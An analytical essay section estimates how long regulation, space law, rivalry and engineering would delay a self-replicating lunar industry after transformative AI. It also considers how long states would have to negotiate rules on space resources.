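The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio frequencies. It took about a year to approve Earendil-1, a single satellite that will reflect sunlight onto Earth, and two and a half years to approve part of SpaceX's second-generation Starlink network. A lunar plant needs far fewer frequencies than Starlink, so a year is a reasonable guess for its approval. Countries also coordinate frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, which no single government can simply overrule.

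No American agency clearly has the power to approve a lunar mine. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) suggests filling the gap with a voluntary certificate, which the office would grant within 120 days of a complete application unless other agencies raised concerns. The office's *Space Commerce Certification* page announces that it chose four companies for a pilot in November 2026, so the 120 days are still a target. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) doubts that the certificate is a complete solution, since several Congresses and administrations have failed to agree on one.

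Repeated approvals could delay a project more than the first one. A certificate covers one mission, which can include several spacecraft if the company can describe their activities in advance. Engineers who redesign a digger after each test may not be able to give that description. If each of six test rounds required a 120-day wait for a new certificate, the waits would add about two years to the 13 months of lunar testing in the earlier example. Approving a range of designs at the start would avoid most of that delay.

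A plant with a reactor would also need nuclear launch approval. Under a 2019 presidential memorandum, the head of the sponsoring agency can authorise a government launch of a reactor with low-enriched uranium, but the president must approve one with more highly enriched fuel. The United States has launched only one reactor, in 1965, so there is no useful record of how long approval takes. A reactor that has never run is only weakly radioactive, which should make the safety case easier. There is also political support, as the White House's stated aim is to lead the world in space nuclear power, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

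Export controls matter mainly to projects with foreign partners, suppliers or launch sites, because American arms-export rules do not treat a launch into space as an export. The controls are also slow to change. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* recounts that the government began reforming its space export rules in 2019, let the effort stall, revived it in 2023 and issued drafts in 2024. A new presidential policy set a deadline of 18 December 2026. A company could lose years waiting for a general reform like this, but a government that wanted a particular project to succeed could grant that project's licences individually.

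### Planetary protection

Planetary protection means keeping Earth's microbes away from places where scientists might look for life, and keeping any alien life away from Earth. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, writes the guidelines. They aren't binding, but space agencies follow them to meet a treaty duty to avoid harmful contamination.

Missions to most of the Moon require little more than paperwork. Those to the polar ice must also list the organic materials they carry, because exhaust and leaks could spoil the ice for research. Missions to some stony asteroids face almost no requirements, while those to carbon-rich asteroids require documentation.

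A lander on Mars may carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores, fewer than a gram of garden soil can contain. The limit is much stricter in places where liquid water might exist. Space agencies meet it by assembling probes in clean rooms and baking or wiping the parts. Doing the same for 10,000 tonnes of diggers and furnaces would require a new kind of factory and perhaps years of preparation. Human crews could not meet the limit, so any government that sends people to Mars will have to relax it first.

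Enforcement is weak. When Israel's Beresheet lander crashed on the Moon in 2019, it was carrying thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive drying out. An American non-profit had put them aboard without telling the launch regulators.

### Is mining in space legal?

Nearly all space law rests on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds every major space power. It bans "national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires states to authorise and supervise them. A voluntary certificate fits that duty awkwardly, since a company could decline to apply. A state must also consult other states before starting an activity that could harmfully interfere with theirs. The treaty sets no deadline for these talks, but it gives nobody a veto, so they needn't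 take more than a few months.

The treaty doesn't mention mining. People who think mining is lawful compare the Moon to the high seas, which no country owns but where anyone can fish and keep the catch. They add that the treaty guarantees free use of space, and that governments have kept lunar samples, and occasionally sold them, without serious objection. The United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell space resources in 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. In 2022 Japan used its law to license ispace to sell lunar soil to NASA, but the company's lander crashed before it could collect any.

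Opponents reply that the treaty bans appropriation "by means of use", and that a state that can't own the Moon can't give its companies title to pieces of it. The treaty also says that the use of space should benefit all countries, which is hard to reconcile with a first-come, first-served rule. The 1979 Moon Agreement went further, calling lunar resources the common heritage of mankind and promising an international system for sharing them, but 80,000 Hours notes that the biggest space powers never joined.

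Under present practice, the legal case for space mining is stronger when the amounts are small. It weakens as industry grows because large-scale mining, unlike fishing, would remove much of the place itself. Stripping four kilometres of rock from the entire Moon to reach line D would be appropriation in any ordinary sense of the word. A factory that occupied a polar ridge for decades would come close to appropriating the ridge, even if it removed little rock.

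The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, reflect the permissive view. More than 50 countries have signed, though not China or Russia. The accords also introduce safety zones, areas around a site where visitors should give notice and coordinate to avoid interference. A zone is supposed to be temporary, no larger than the activity requires, and open to others. Those conditions suit a research base better than a factory that doubles in size every two years, because the factory's zone would keep growing and might never end.

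The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has a working group on space resources, whose plan runs to 2027 and should end in recommended principles. 80,000 Hours calls it slow moving. The committee works by consensus, so any of its more than 100 members can hold up a text. The principles would not be binding, so a company with a national licence doesn't have to wait for them.

A court could not easily stop the first space mine, because the Outer Space Treaty has no tribunal that states must obey. Legal doubt is more likely to cause delay by worrying investors and insurers. A government could reassure them with guarantees or, in the extreme case, leave the treaty, which requires one year's notice.

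### Who might object

So far, objections to lunar missions have caused hardly any delay. In January 2024 the Navajo Nation, for whom the Moon is sacred, asked the US government to postpone a private lander carrying human remains, but the rocket took off on schedule. Astronomers and others objected to Earendil-1, but the FCC ruled that most of their concerns were outside its authority. A large lunar industry would provoke stronger opposition, particularly from radio astronomers, who value the far side of the Moon because it blocks radio noise from Earth.

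People who live near a proposed launch site can block it. Camden County in Georgia won a federal spaceport licence in December 2021 after years of planning, and three months later its voters blocked the purchase of the land. Inman and colleagues report that the FAA is now inclined to reconsider the site. Robot labour can build a pad in weeks, but local opposition could still stop the project, so planners in a hurry would probably prefer platforms at sea or military land.

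Governments would worry that industrial equipment in space could be used as weapons. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, but much industrial equipment also has military uses. A tonne of lunar material reaches Earth at about 11 kilometres per second, with as much energy as 14 tonnes of TNT. A mass driver that launched 150 tonnes a second could send the energy of the Hiroshima bomb towards Earth every seven seconds, though the atmosphere would absorb much of it unless the pieces were large and dense. Rival governments would at least want inspections. The treaty gives them a right to visit lunar stations after reasonable notice, but they would need a way to get there.

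### Does rivalry speed things up?

Competition between countries has often helped governments overcome domestic obstacles. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969. The 2025 executive order gives as one reason for faster licensing the need to develop new space industries in America "rather than by our adversaries". A government that believed the first self-growing industry would dominate space could treat environmental reviews, spore limits and export forms as minor.

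But rivals can also delay each other. American law has restricted direct cooperation between NASA and China since 2011, which makes even routine coordination harder. China and Russia are planning a lunar base together outside the Artemis Accords. A state that wanted to delay a competitor could occupy the best polar ridge, refuse to coordinate frequencies, or stop exports of a rare material.

It could also use force. According to 80,000 Hours, India, China, the United States and Russia are all developing weapons that can disable satellites, and some have tested them. A seed would be most exposed during the months of delivery, because each lunar ship has to wait in low orbit for its tankers. Blowing up a ship would scatter debris among the attacker's own satellites, so a cyberattack or an unexplained fire at a launch site is more plausible. Losing one ship might delay delivery by a few weeks,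 but a war between major powers could stop launches for years.

Rivalry will probably shorten the early delays, because a company needs permission from its own government, not its competitors'. Rivalry becomes more dangerous later, when the industry is large enough to frighten people but still depends on chips from Earth.

### Months, or years?

| Permission or obstacle | Likely time for a lunar project | Could a determined US government waive it? |
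|---|---|---|
| Launch licence | 3–6 months | Mostly |
| Environmental review of a launch site | About 20 months | Largely, if courts agree |
| Radio licence | About a year | The American part |
| Approval of a novel activity | 4 months as proposed, repeated for redesigns | Yes |
| Nuclear launch approval | Unknown for a modern reactor | Yes, the president has the final say |
| Planetary protection | Weeks or months, but perhaps years for Mars | Yes, at some diplomatic cost |
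| Export licences | Months, or years if the rules must change | Yes |
| Lawsuits and local votes | Months to years | Only in part |
| Sabotage or war | Weeks to years | No |

A solar-powered lunar project would wait a little over three years if it applied for its launch licence, site review, radio licence and mining approval one after another. Applying for all four at once would cut the wait to about 20 months, nearly all of which could overlap with designing and testing the plant. With strong government support, the wait might be three to six months and add nothing to the project's total time.

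Ordinary politics could delay large-scale space industry by one to three years, mostly through lawsuits over launch sites and repeated approvals during testing. Industry on Mars could take several years longer unless governments relaxed the limits on bacterial spores carried by spacecraft.

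## Adding up the stages: three worked timelines

The slow, middle and fast timelines below differ in their assumptions about AI and robots. In the middle and fast cases, AI matches human experts and thinks roughly ten times as fast. In the slow case, reliable robots become widespread late, and lunar testing goes no faster than it would today. All three timelines start when transformative AI arrives and include sending a 10,000-tonne seed to the Moon.

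| Input, in years | Slow | Middle | Fast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for robots that can do every physical job | 10 | 2 | 0 | Judged |
| First doubling of industry on Earth | 7 | 4 | 2.5 | Modelled |
| Development, up to a pilot plant's first product | 9 | 3.5 | 2 | Judged |
| Pilot plant reaches full output | 3 | 1 | 1 | Modelled (slow), judged (others) |
| Legal and political delay to lunar tests | 3 | 1 | 0 | Judged from past approvals |
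| Launching the seed, at 1,100, 2,000 or 10,000 flights a year | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Modelled |
| Flight to the Moon | Days | Days | Days | Measured |
| Assembly, until local plants make most new equipment | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | Judged |
| Doubling time after that | 5 | 2 | 0.33 | Modelled for Earth, judged for the Moon |

Only the flight time was measured. The middle case allows for one failed design on the Moon, which adds a year and a half. It also allows two years for assembly, the length of one machine generation in the plan by Metzger and colleagues. The three doubling times come from the earlier estimates for off-world industry.

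Progress could also be slower than the slow case. In the discussion with Cotra, Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never arriving.

### Which stages overlap

Adding up every row, with 17.6 doublings at the end, gives 126.5, 49.5 and 12.1 years to line C (20 terawatts). These totals are too long because two chains of work can run at the same time. Engineers can develop the pilot plant, which needs dozens of good robots rather than millions, while robots spread and Earth's factories build rockets and the seed.

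The seed has to wait for both chains. If it left before the pilot plant had run for a while, the operators would land 10,000 tonnes of machinery with the same faults as the pilot plant. Launch site reviews are finished while the rockets are being built, so the legal delay in the table covers only approvals and lawsuits that hold up tests on the Moon.

| Years after transformative AI | Slow | Middle | Fast |
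|---|---|---|---|
| Line A, first useful tonnage | 9 + 3 = 12 | 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Pilot plant at full output | 12 + 3 = 15 | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Earth's factories ready | 10 + 7 = 17 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| Seed leaves (the later of the two rows above) | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Line B, growth mainly from local output | 17 + 1.5 + 5 = 23.5 | 6 + 0.8 + 2 = 8.8 | 3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 3.7 |
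| Line C, 20 terawatts | 23.5 + 17.6 × 5 = 111.5 | 8.8 + 17.6 × 2 = 44 | 3.7 + 17.6 × 0.33 = 9.6 |

The slow figure for line C is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that nobody improves the machines in 88 years. If the doubling time fell from five years to two after the first six doublings, the industry would reach line C in year 77.

Line D (1% of the Sun's output) is about 37.5 doublings further on. If doubling times stayed constant, the three timelines would reach it in years 299, 119 and 22. Collectors as light as those in the Mercury calculation would save about six doublings, or 13 years in the middle case.

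### Checking the middle case

Two of the middle case's assumptions can be checked against other people's designs. One is the two-year doubling time. Turyshev's pilot plant design has 100 tonnes of machinery and 22.8 tonnes of power and cooling equipment, and makes 100 tonnes of product a year. If that product were the right mix of parts, the plant would make its own weight in 1.2 years. It takes three years to reach full output, which is roughly equivalent to a lag of a year and a half. With these figures, the growth equation from the section on travel times gives a doubling time of about 1.6 years before any allowance for wear, so two years looks reasonable.

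The other assumption is that industry delivers 10 watts per kilogram of equipment. Ellery assumes that a 20-tonne factory module needs 2 megawatts. Supplying that much in full sunlight would take about 74 tonnes of solar panels made from lunar soil. Averaged over day and night, the module and panels together deliver about 11 watts per kilogram.

Closure is harder to check, but we can calculate when the industry would need it. With 62,500 tonnes of deliveries a year and no stockpiling, closure in the middle case doesn't have to reach 90% until 15 years after line B, or 99% until 22 years after. In the fast case, those limits are only 20 and 32 months. Engineers in the middle case can therefore solve most of the closure problem on the Moon, while those in the fast case have to solve nearly all of it before the seed leaves.

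### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows how many years the middle case's date moves when one input changes at a time. A minus sign means an earlier date.

| Change | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time halved to one year | 0 | 0 | −17.6 |
| Nobody leaves until solar panels cover Earth's land | Up to +15.5 | +15 | +15 |
| Launches capped at 145 a year | About 0 | +10.2 | +10.2 or far more |
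| Robots take 10 years to arrive instead of 2 | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Pilot plant delayed five years | +5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Legal delay of 3 years instead of 1 | +2 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Seed ten times larger | 0 | +7.2 | +0.6 |

Line A depends on testing and permission. Transit time hardly matters for a first site on the Moon, but it would for one on Mars, or on Mercury by the eight-year route. Line B depends more on conditions on Earth, because the seed can't leave until there are enough robots and rockets and somebody wants to send it.

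Doubling time affects line C by far the most. Changing only that input moves line C to year 15 with the fast value and year 97 with the slow one. Even with the slow case's late start, an industry with the fast case's doubling time would reach line C in year 29.

The launch cap is the exception, because it could stop the industry from reaching line C at all. US licences granted or pending would allow 145 flights a year. At that rate, the pilot plant could be landed within two months, but the seed would take 11 years. The rockets would then bring only 900 tonnes of imports a year. In the middle case, the industry could keep doubling on that only if closure averaged about 99.998%. At 99.9%, growth would level off and line C would be more than 2,000 years away.

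With so few launches, a smaller seed would be better. A 1,000-tonne seed would arrive in just over a year and reach line C about three years sooner than a 10,000-tonne one. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* suggests that building up from simple machines could take less than a tenth of the launch mass of a complete 100-tonne factory.

A larger seed barely changes line C in the table because 100,000 tonnes would take eight years to launch at 2,000 flights a year. If the operators put each shipment to use as it landed, the industry would reach line C about four years earlier than in the middle case.

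Waiting until Earth is full adds 15 years to the timeline if the seed stays the same size. But by then industry on Earth would be more than 300 times as large and might send a seed of a million tonnes. That would cut the delay by 13 years, if people accepted 160,000 launches and their effects on the atmosphere. Not everyone is likely to want to wait, either. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, the post's author argues that a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by going into space first.

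### Why published estimates differ

Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury project reaches line C about 11 years after its first panels start working, while the middle case takes 37 years after the seed lands. About 10 years of this roughly 26-year gap come from starting power, because the project's first square kilometre of panels delivers 3 gigawatts, about thirty times as much as the lunar seed. Assembly accounts for another 2 years, and the project's eight-month doubling time accounts for the remaining 14.

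Metzger and colleagues' plan starts with much less equipment, but its faster growth nearly makes up for that. In the slower version, the industry weighs 156 tonnes after about 20 years and then doubles roughly once a year. Reaching line C's 2 billion tonnes would take almost 24 more doublings, or until about 44 years after the first landing.

The informal forecast of 20 to 60 years for a full Dyson swarm implies much faster growth than the middle case and is closer to the fast case. A 10,000-tonne seed would need about 62 doublings to capture all the Sun's output at 10 watts per kilogram, so each doubling could take only 4 to 12 months. Lighter collectors would allow slightly longer doubling times. The forecast excludes the years before construction starts.

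Musk's target of a self-growing lunar city by early 2036 most closely matches line B. The middle case would meet that target only if transformative AI arrived by about spring 2027, and the fast case only if it arrived by mid-2032.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is treating a lag as a doubling time, as forum readers have done with the five years in the Mercury calculation. The educational channel Kurzgesagt does something similar in its sources for a video on Dyson spheres, where it multiplies 60 doublings by the month it takes to build a collector and gets five years. With a one-month lag, Armstrong and Sandberg's other assumptions would give a doubling time of 12 days.

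The error can also make growth look too fast. A lunar plant might start producing three months after work on it begins, but need a year to make its own weight in machinery. Using three months as its doubling time would cut the estimated time for 17.6 doublings from nearly 18 years to about four.

People can also count a stage twice. The pilot plant is already part of development, for example, and the energy payback time is already part of the doubling time. Double counting is easiest to miss with construction delays. The 1.2-year doubling time in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, from which the two-year lunar figure comes, already includes an average wait of six months for buildings. Adding another six months to each doubling would put line C almost nine years too late. This average wait is shorter than the construction time because builders commit materials gradually. A factory that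 takes six months to build ties up its materials for about three months on average.

A short doubling time for one part of an industry doesn't show that the whole industry can grow that fast. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* describes a minimal solar power system that could double in 16 days. If robots, chips and machine tools doubled as quickly, an industry at line B would reach line C in about nine months, but nobody has shown that they could.

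Physical limits also constrain exponential growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours. At that rate, a lunar seed would reach line C in five weeks, but energy alone would limit an industry with light solar arrays to one doubling about every 40 days.

The fast case has the same problem at line D if the material comes from Mercury, because the last doubling would lift half the rock in four months. Slowing the work to stay within thequantummilkman's heat limit (4 to 41 years at 1,000 kelvin) would move line D from year 22 to somewhere between about year 25 and year 60.

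### Early signs

Several of these inputs will become clearer before any seed leaves Earth.

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | Favours the slow case | Favours the fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot production | Doubles about every 3 years | No change in pace | Doubles every year or faster |
| Starship flights | 4 in eleven months | Double every 22 months, as Falcon's did | Double every few months |
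| Longest run of NASA's lunar-soil reactor | Nine hours | Repeated failures within weeks | A year, with robots doing the repairs |
| Factory on Earth that copies itself from ore | None | Many parts still imported | Above 99.9% closure |
| Pilot plant on the Moon | None | Three years or more to full output | A year or less |

Robot production may be the first to change. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output can't grow much faster than its present trend until new factories open. The supply of precision gears called reducers now limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times today's output. At that rate, it would take 40 years to make 20 million robots, a number the model of Earth's build-up reaches in about four years. A rush to build reducer factories would therefore be an early sign of a faster timeline.

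If Starship's flight rate doubled as quickly as Falcon's did, it would grow from 4 flights a year to 2,000, which is nine doublings, by about 2043. The middle case needs 2,000 flights a year six years after transformative AI, so if the AI arrives before about 2037, Starship's flight rate has to grow faster than Falcon's did.

The best evidence about doubling time would come from a pilot plant on the Moon. Turyshev recommends judging such a plant by its usable output, commissioning time, imports, working life and total power use. At full output, Turyshev's design still needs 16.1 tonnes of imports for every 100 tonnes it makes. If a growing industry never improved on that ratio, 62,500 tonnes of deliveries a year would let it keep doubling only until it weighed about 1.1 million tonnes and produced 11 gigawatts.

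## How long the negotiating window stays open

The negotiating window is the period in which states can still agree on rules for space resources, before one actor is so far ahead that it sees no point in agreeing. Governments that wait for a working pilot plant on the Moon before discussing those rules could have very little time left. In the fast case, local plants are making most new equipment only 20 months after the first useful product.

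### When the window opens

The negotiating window opens when governments take large-scale space industry seriously enough to bargain over it, and they don't yet. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that proposals for governing space expansion could be popular if the relevant parties discussed them seriously. Forethought presumes they don't because they think very rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. In the middle case, space industry reaches line B (growth mainly from local output) 8.8 years after transformative AI, so a government that expects such AI in the early 2030s has good reason to start talks now.

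Early talks are also easier in one respect, because nobody knows yet who will win. Forethought argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Once a country is certain of its lead, it no longer faces that gamble and has less reason to share.

### When it closes

The negotiating window may stay open past line B, the simplest choice of closing date. After line B the leader depends less and less on anyone else, but it would still need chips from Earth. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the chip supply chain, which gives them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They would keep some of that power for as long as lunar factories imported chips.

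The window might instead stay open until catching up would require more than rivals are willing to give up. Or it might close before line B, if growth on Earth has already made one country so dominant that it doesn't need to bargain about space.

### The price of starting late

If two industries start at the same size and double at the same rate, the later one stays behind by a constant factor:

size ratio = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

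If output on Earth doubles every year, as Binder calculates, a two-year head start means four times the output. The penalty for starting late off Earth depends heavily on which estimate of the doubling time is right.

| Doubling time | One year late | Two years late | Four years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (slow case) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 years (middle case) | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
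| 1 year (automated economy on Earth) | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 months (fast case) | 8 times | 64 times | 4,100 times |

The forecaster who expects a full Dyson swarm to take 20 to 60 years has modelled a steep penalty for starting late. In that model, the first mover's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. A rival who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, for example $40 billion instead of $500 million. An 80-fold increase in four years means the area doubles every seven or eight months on average, close to the rate implied by the Mercury calculation.

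Launch capacity might limit the rival before money did. A seed eighty times larger than a 10,000-tonne one would weigh 800,000 tonnes. Landing it would take nearly 13 years even with 10,000 flights a year, and the leader would keep growing all that time.

A rival that lands equipment year after year can still catch up if the gap is small enough. When both industries grow at the same rate, the gap between them grows at that rate too, and only the rival's new deliveries shrink it. Therefore

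largest gap a rival can close = yearly deliveries ÷ growth rate

The growth rate in the middle case is 0.35 a year. A rival landing 12,500 tonnes a year on 2,000 flights could close a gap of up to 36,000 tonnes if the leader had stopped importing whole machines. A leader with 10,000 tonnes at line B would take 3.7 years to pass that size. Under the doubling times and flight rates of the other two cases, rivals would have 11.6 years after line B in the slow case and about six months in the fast one.

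Latecomers can also copy designs that the leader had to discover by trial and error. Suppose a rival starts four years late in the middle case, but copies the best machines and doubles every 18 months instead of every two years. It would catch up 12 years after its own start, long before either industry reached line C (20 terawatts). So in a slow-growing industry, even a rival that can't afford a bigger seed might recover from a late start.

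Large gaps may never arise. The forum commenter kokotajlod agrees that a one-year gap would be decisive, but argues that rivals with the technology would therefore not allow one, because waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. This argument is persuasive for rivals that have the technology and know the race has begun, but a country without large reusable rockets can't start on time. If two rivals started within months of each other, the window could stay open well past line B, because neither could ignore the other.

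### Dominance on Earth

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how a country might become dominant without going to space or attacking anyone. Once an economy can build its own workers, growth may speed up as it gets larger, so a country that starts ahead pulls further ahead. Trade prevents this if the leader has less than half of world output, because everyone else can form a larger trading bloc and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take it past half, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

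In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Forethought's main doubt is whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to help foreign factories build robots, which would then be abroad. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong post predicts much less copying once AIs do the research, because no humans would know the secrets. The commenter thinks a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then be enough for even a small nation to outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked or embargoed it.

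Space could make such a lead permanent. Without space resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and other countries would catch up. The leader could prevent this by taking most of the solar system's resources while still ahead. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources.

The Dyson swarm forecaster had a similar exchange with a commenter who thought Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that one country could win without leaving it. If so, competition in space would add little. The forecaster replied that space may offer its own advantages to whoever arrives first, such as the chance to shut others out, and that growth on Earth eventually reaches a limit. The forecaster guesses that events on Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future and competition for the Sun's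 energy about 30%.

Earth has enough room for the commenter's scenario. If China covered its whole territory with solar panels while energy use elsewhere stayed the same, it would have 97% of the world's energy. Covering a tenth of its territory would give it about three-quarters. But energy use elsewhere is unlikely to stay the same if other countries can buy or copy the robots.

### Launch capacity as leverage

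In a November podcast announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in regular service. The figure is plausible because everyone except SpaceX launched roughly 500 tonnes in 2025. If that total didn't grow, about 500 Starship flights a year would be enough, though that is far more than the handful Starship makes now.

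A 99% share would nearly eliminate a rival's chance of catching up. If American companies made 2,000 flights a year, everyone else could make the equivalent of about 20 and land 125 tonnes a year on the Moon. At that rate, a 10,000-tonne seed would take 80 years to deliver. In the middle case, rivals could make up a gap of at most about 360 tonnes, so by this measure the window would close as soon as the Americans had landed a small part of their seed.

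Parrack and Davidson also consider whether the United States could lock rivals out of space altogether. One possible tool is Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system with interceptors in orbit, since a weapon that can hit a climbing missile could also hit a climbing rocket. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. Shooting down another nuclear power's rockets would risk a war that could destroy the launch sites the US lead depends on.

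Refusing to carry a rival's cargo would be much less dangerous and might work nearly as well for several years, but it would also push China to build its own large rockets faster. CSIS's *Strategic Trajectories* reports that China's rocket and satellite factories, supply chains and launch sites are mostly domestic, which would limit the effect of export bans. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, one contributor wants the United States to build fuel depots in space to turn its lead in heavy rockets into lasting dominance. Kari Bingen of CSIS warns there that the American lead isn't guaranteed.

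The lead could be worth more as something to trade. Parrack and Davidson discuss how it might shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even without a space race. For example, the United States could offer China launches or a reserved share of lunar sites in return for limits on the growth of Chinese industry on Earth. However, most of the launch capacity belongs to one company, SpaceX. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares today's space firms to the European East India Companies, which gathered market power and exploited unclear laws at the edge of state control. The US government can still refuse launch licences, so it could more easily limit SpaceX than guarantee that SpaceX would carry Chinese cargo.

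### How long agreements take

The table gives the length of the window in years. The first number in each cell applies if serious talks begin when transformative AI arrives, and the second applies if they begin at line A, when a plant on the Moon produces its first useful tonnage.

| The window closes when | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country passes half of world output | 19 / 7 | 7.2 / 2.7 | 3.2 / 1.2 |
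| The leader's industry reaches line B | 23.5 / 11.5 | 8.8 / 4.3 | 3.7 / 1.7 |
| A rival with equal launch capacity can't catch up | 35 / 23 | 12.5 / 8 | 4.2 / 2.2 |

The top row is a minimum. It assumes that a country with a quarter of world output automates first, that output elsewhere doesn't grow, and that the country's output takes half as long to double the second time as the first.

The Outer Space Treaty took effect 16 months after the United States and the Soviet Union put forward drafts in June 1966. That would fit every window in the table except the shortest. But the United Nations had already adopted a declaration of principles in 1963, and the treaty mostly ruled out things that neither side was about to do. Dividing up lunar ridges that both sides want would be much harder.

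Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global network of communications satellites, took longer. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. That nine-year process would slightly outlast the window to line B in the middle case, even if talks started the day transformative AI arrived.

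The closest precedent for space mining rules is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers minerals on the deep seabed. The conference opened in 1973 and agreed a text in 1982, but the convention took effect only in 1994, after governments had rewritten the mining rules. A space mining agreement that also took 21 years would be finished before the negotiating window closed only in the slow case.

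Forethought thinks countries other than the United States joined Intelsat partly because its first agreements were temporary. So a short interim deal on lunar sites that left the division of the solar system for later could be quicker to negotiate and easier to sign. But the leader might stall when it expired, because its position would have improved in the meantime.

### Rules that take effect at a trigger

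States that think large-scale space industry is unlikely might accept rules that apply only if it happens. Forethought's two example triggers are the start of an intelligence explosion and the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Sceptics give up almost nothing by agreeing to such a rule, and nobody yet knows whose industry it will restrict.

One per cent is a late trigger for an industry that grows by doubling. Measured by energy, it would be about 200 gigawatts, 1% of today's world use. In the middle case, the lunar industry would reach that after 11 of the 17.6 doublings between line B and line C, or 31 years after transformative AI, when all the closing dates in the table would have passed. In the fast case, the industry would reach the trigger in year seven and overtake today's world energy use a little over two years later.

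If revenue triggers a treaty's rules, they could take effect too soon. Satellite services and the equipment people use to receive them already bring in revenue equal to around half a per cent of world output, so a boom in satellite internet could activate rules meant for lunar mines. To avoid this, the treaty would have to count only what factories produce off Earth.

A trigger based on cargo would be earlier and easier to check. The rules could take effect once any one actor had landed 1,000 tonnes on the Moon. A pilot plant of about 120 tonnes would fall well below that threshold, while a full seed would pass it after about 160 launches, which would be too many to hide. At 2,000 flights a year, those launches would take about a month, so states would have to agree on the rules beforehand. A trigger based on an intelligence explosion would probably come earlier still, but states could argue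 for years about whether one had begun.

Forethought also recommends that new laws expire unless governments renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. A fixed number of years suits space industry badly, because 20 years is four doublings in the slow case and 60 in the fast one. A rule that came up for renewal after every three doublings would keep pace with the industry in either case.

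### What would shorten the window

A fast takeoff would hurt negotiations most, since even talks that started when transformative AI arrived would have only three or four years. Secrecy could shorten the useful part of the window further, because rivals can't respond to a project they don't know about. The Dyson swarm forecaster suggests that a company could pass off its early collectors as the power supply for an asteroid mine. Very thin collectors would be nearly invisible edge-on, and the Sun's glare would hide work on the far side of Earth's orbit. Even so, the forecaster sees only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide the project, and then only briefly. Another commenter replied that the project would be "the opposite of discreet" because it would take an effort larger than Apollo.

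A lunar race would probably bring the seed's departure forward by less than people expect. Even if governments built all the rockets and machinery before transformative AI arrived, the seed in the middle case would still have to wait for the pilot plant and would leave only six months earlier. Skipping the plant's trial run would save another year, at the risk of landing 10,000 tonnes of faulty machines. A race would do more harm by creating distrust, which could use up several years of negotiating time.

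### What would lengthen it

Slowing AI development is the most discussed way to gain time, although its supporters want the time for AI safety. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

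Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help to build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, which could grow over time. If five such waits remained before transformative AI, the legal version would add at most 10 to 15 months and Anthropic's version about 10 weeks. This extra time would help only if governments were already negotiating about space. A slowdown after transformative AI arrives would lengthen the negotiating window itself if it delayed the pilot plant.

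Amodei also wants the United States to keep export controls on China while coordinating with it on safety. Slower progress gives negotiators more time to reach an agreement on space, but controls that prevent China from copying American technology make it more likely that one side will become dominant on Earth.

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they will also open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue's stated subject is the risks and benefits of AI, so one side would have to add space resources to the agenda.

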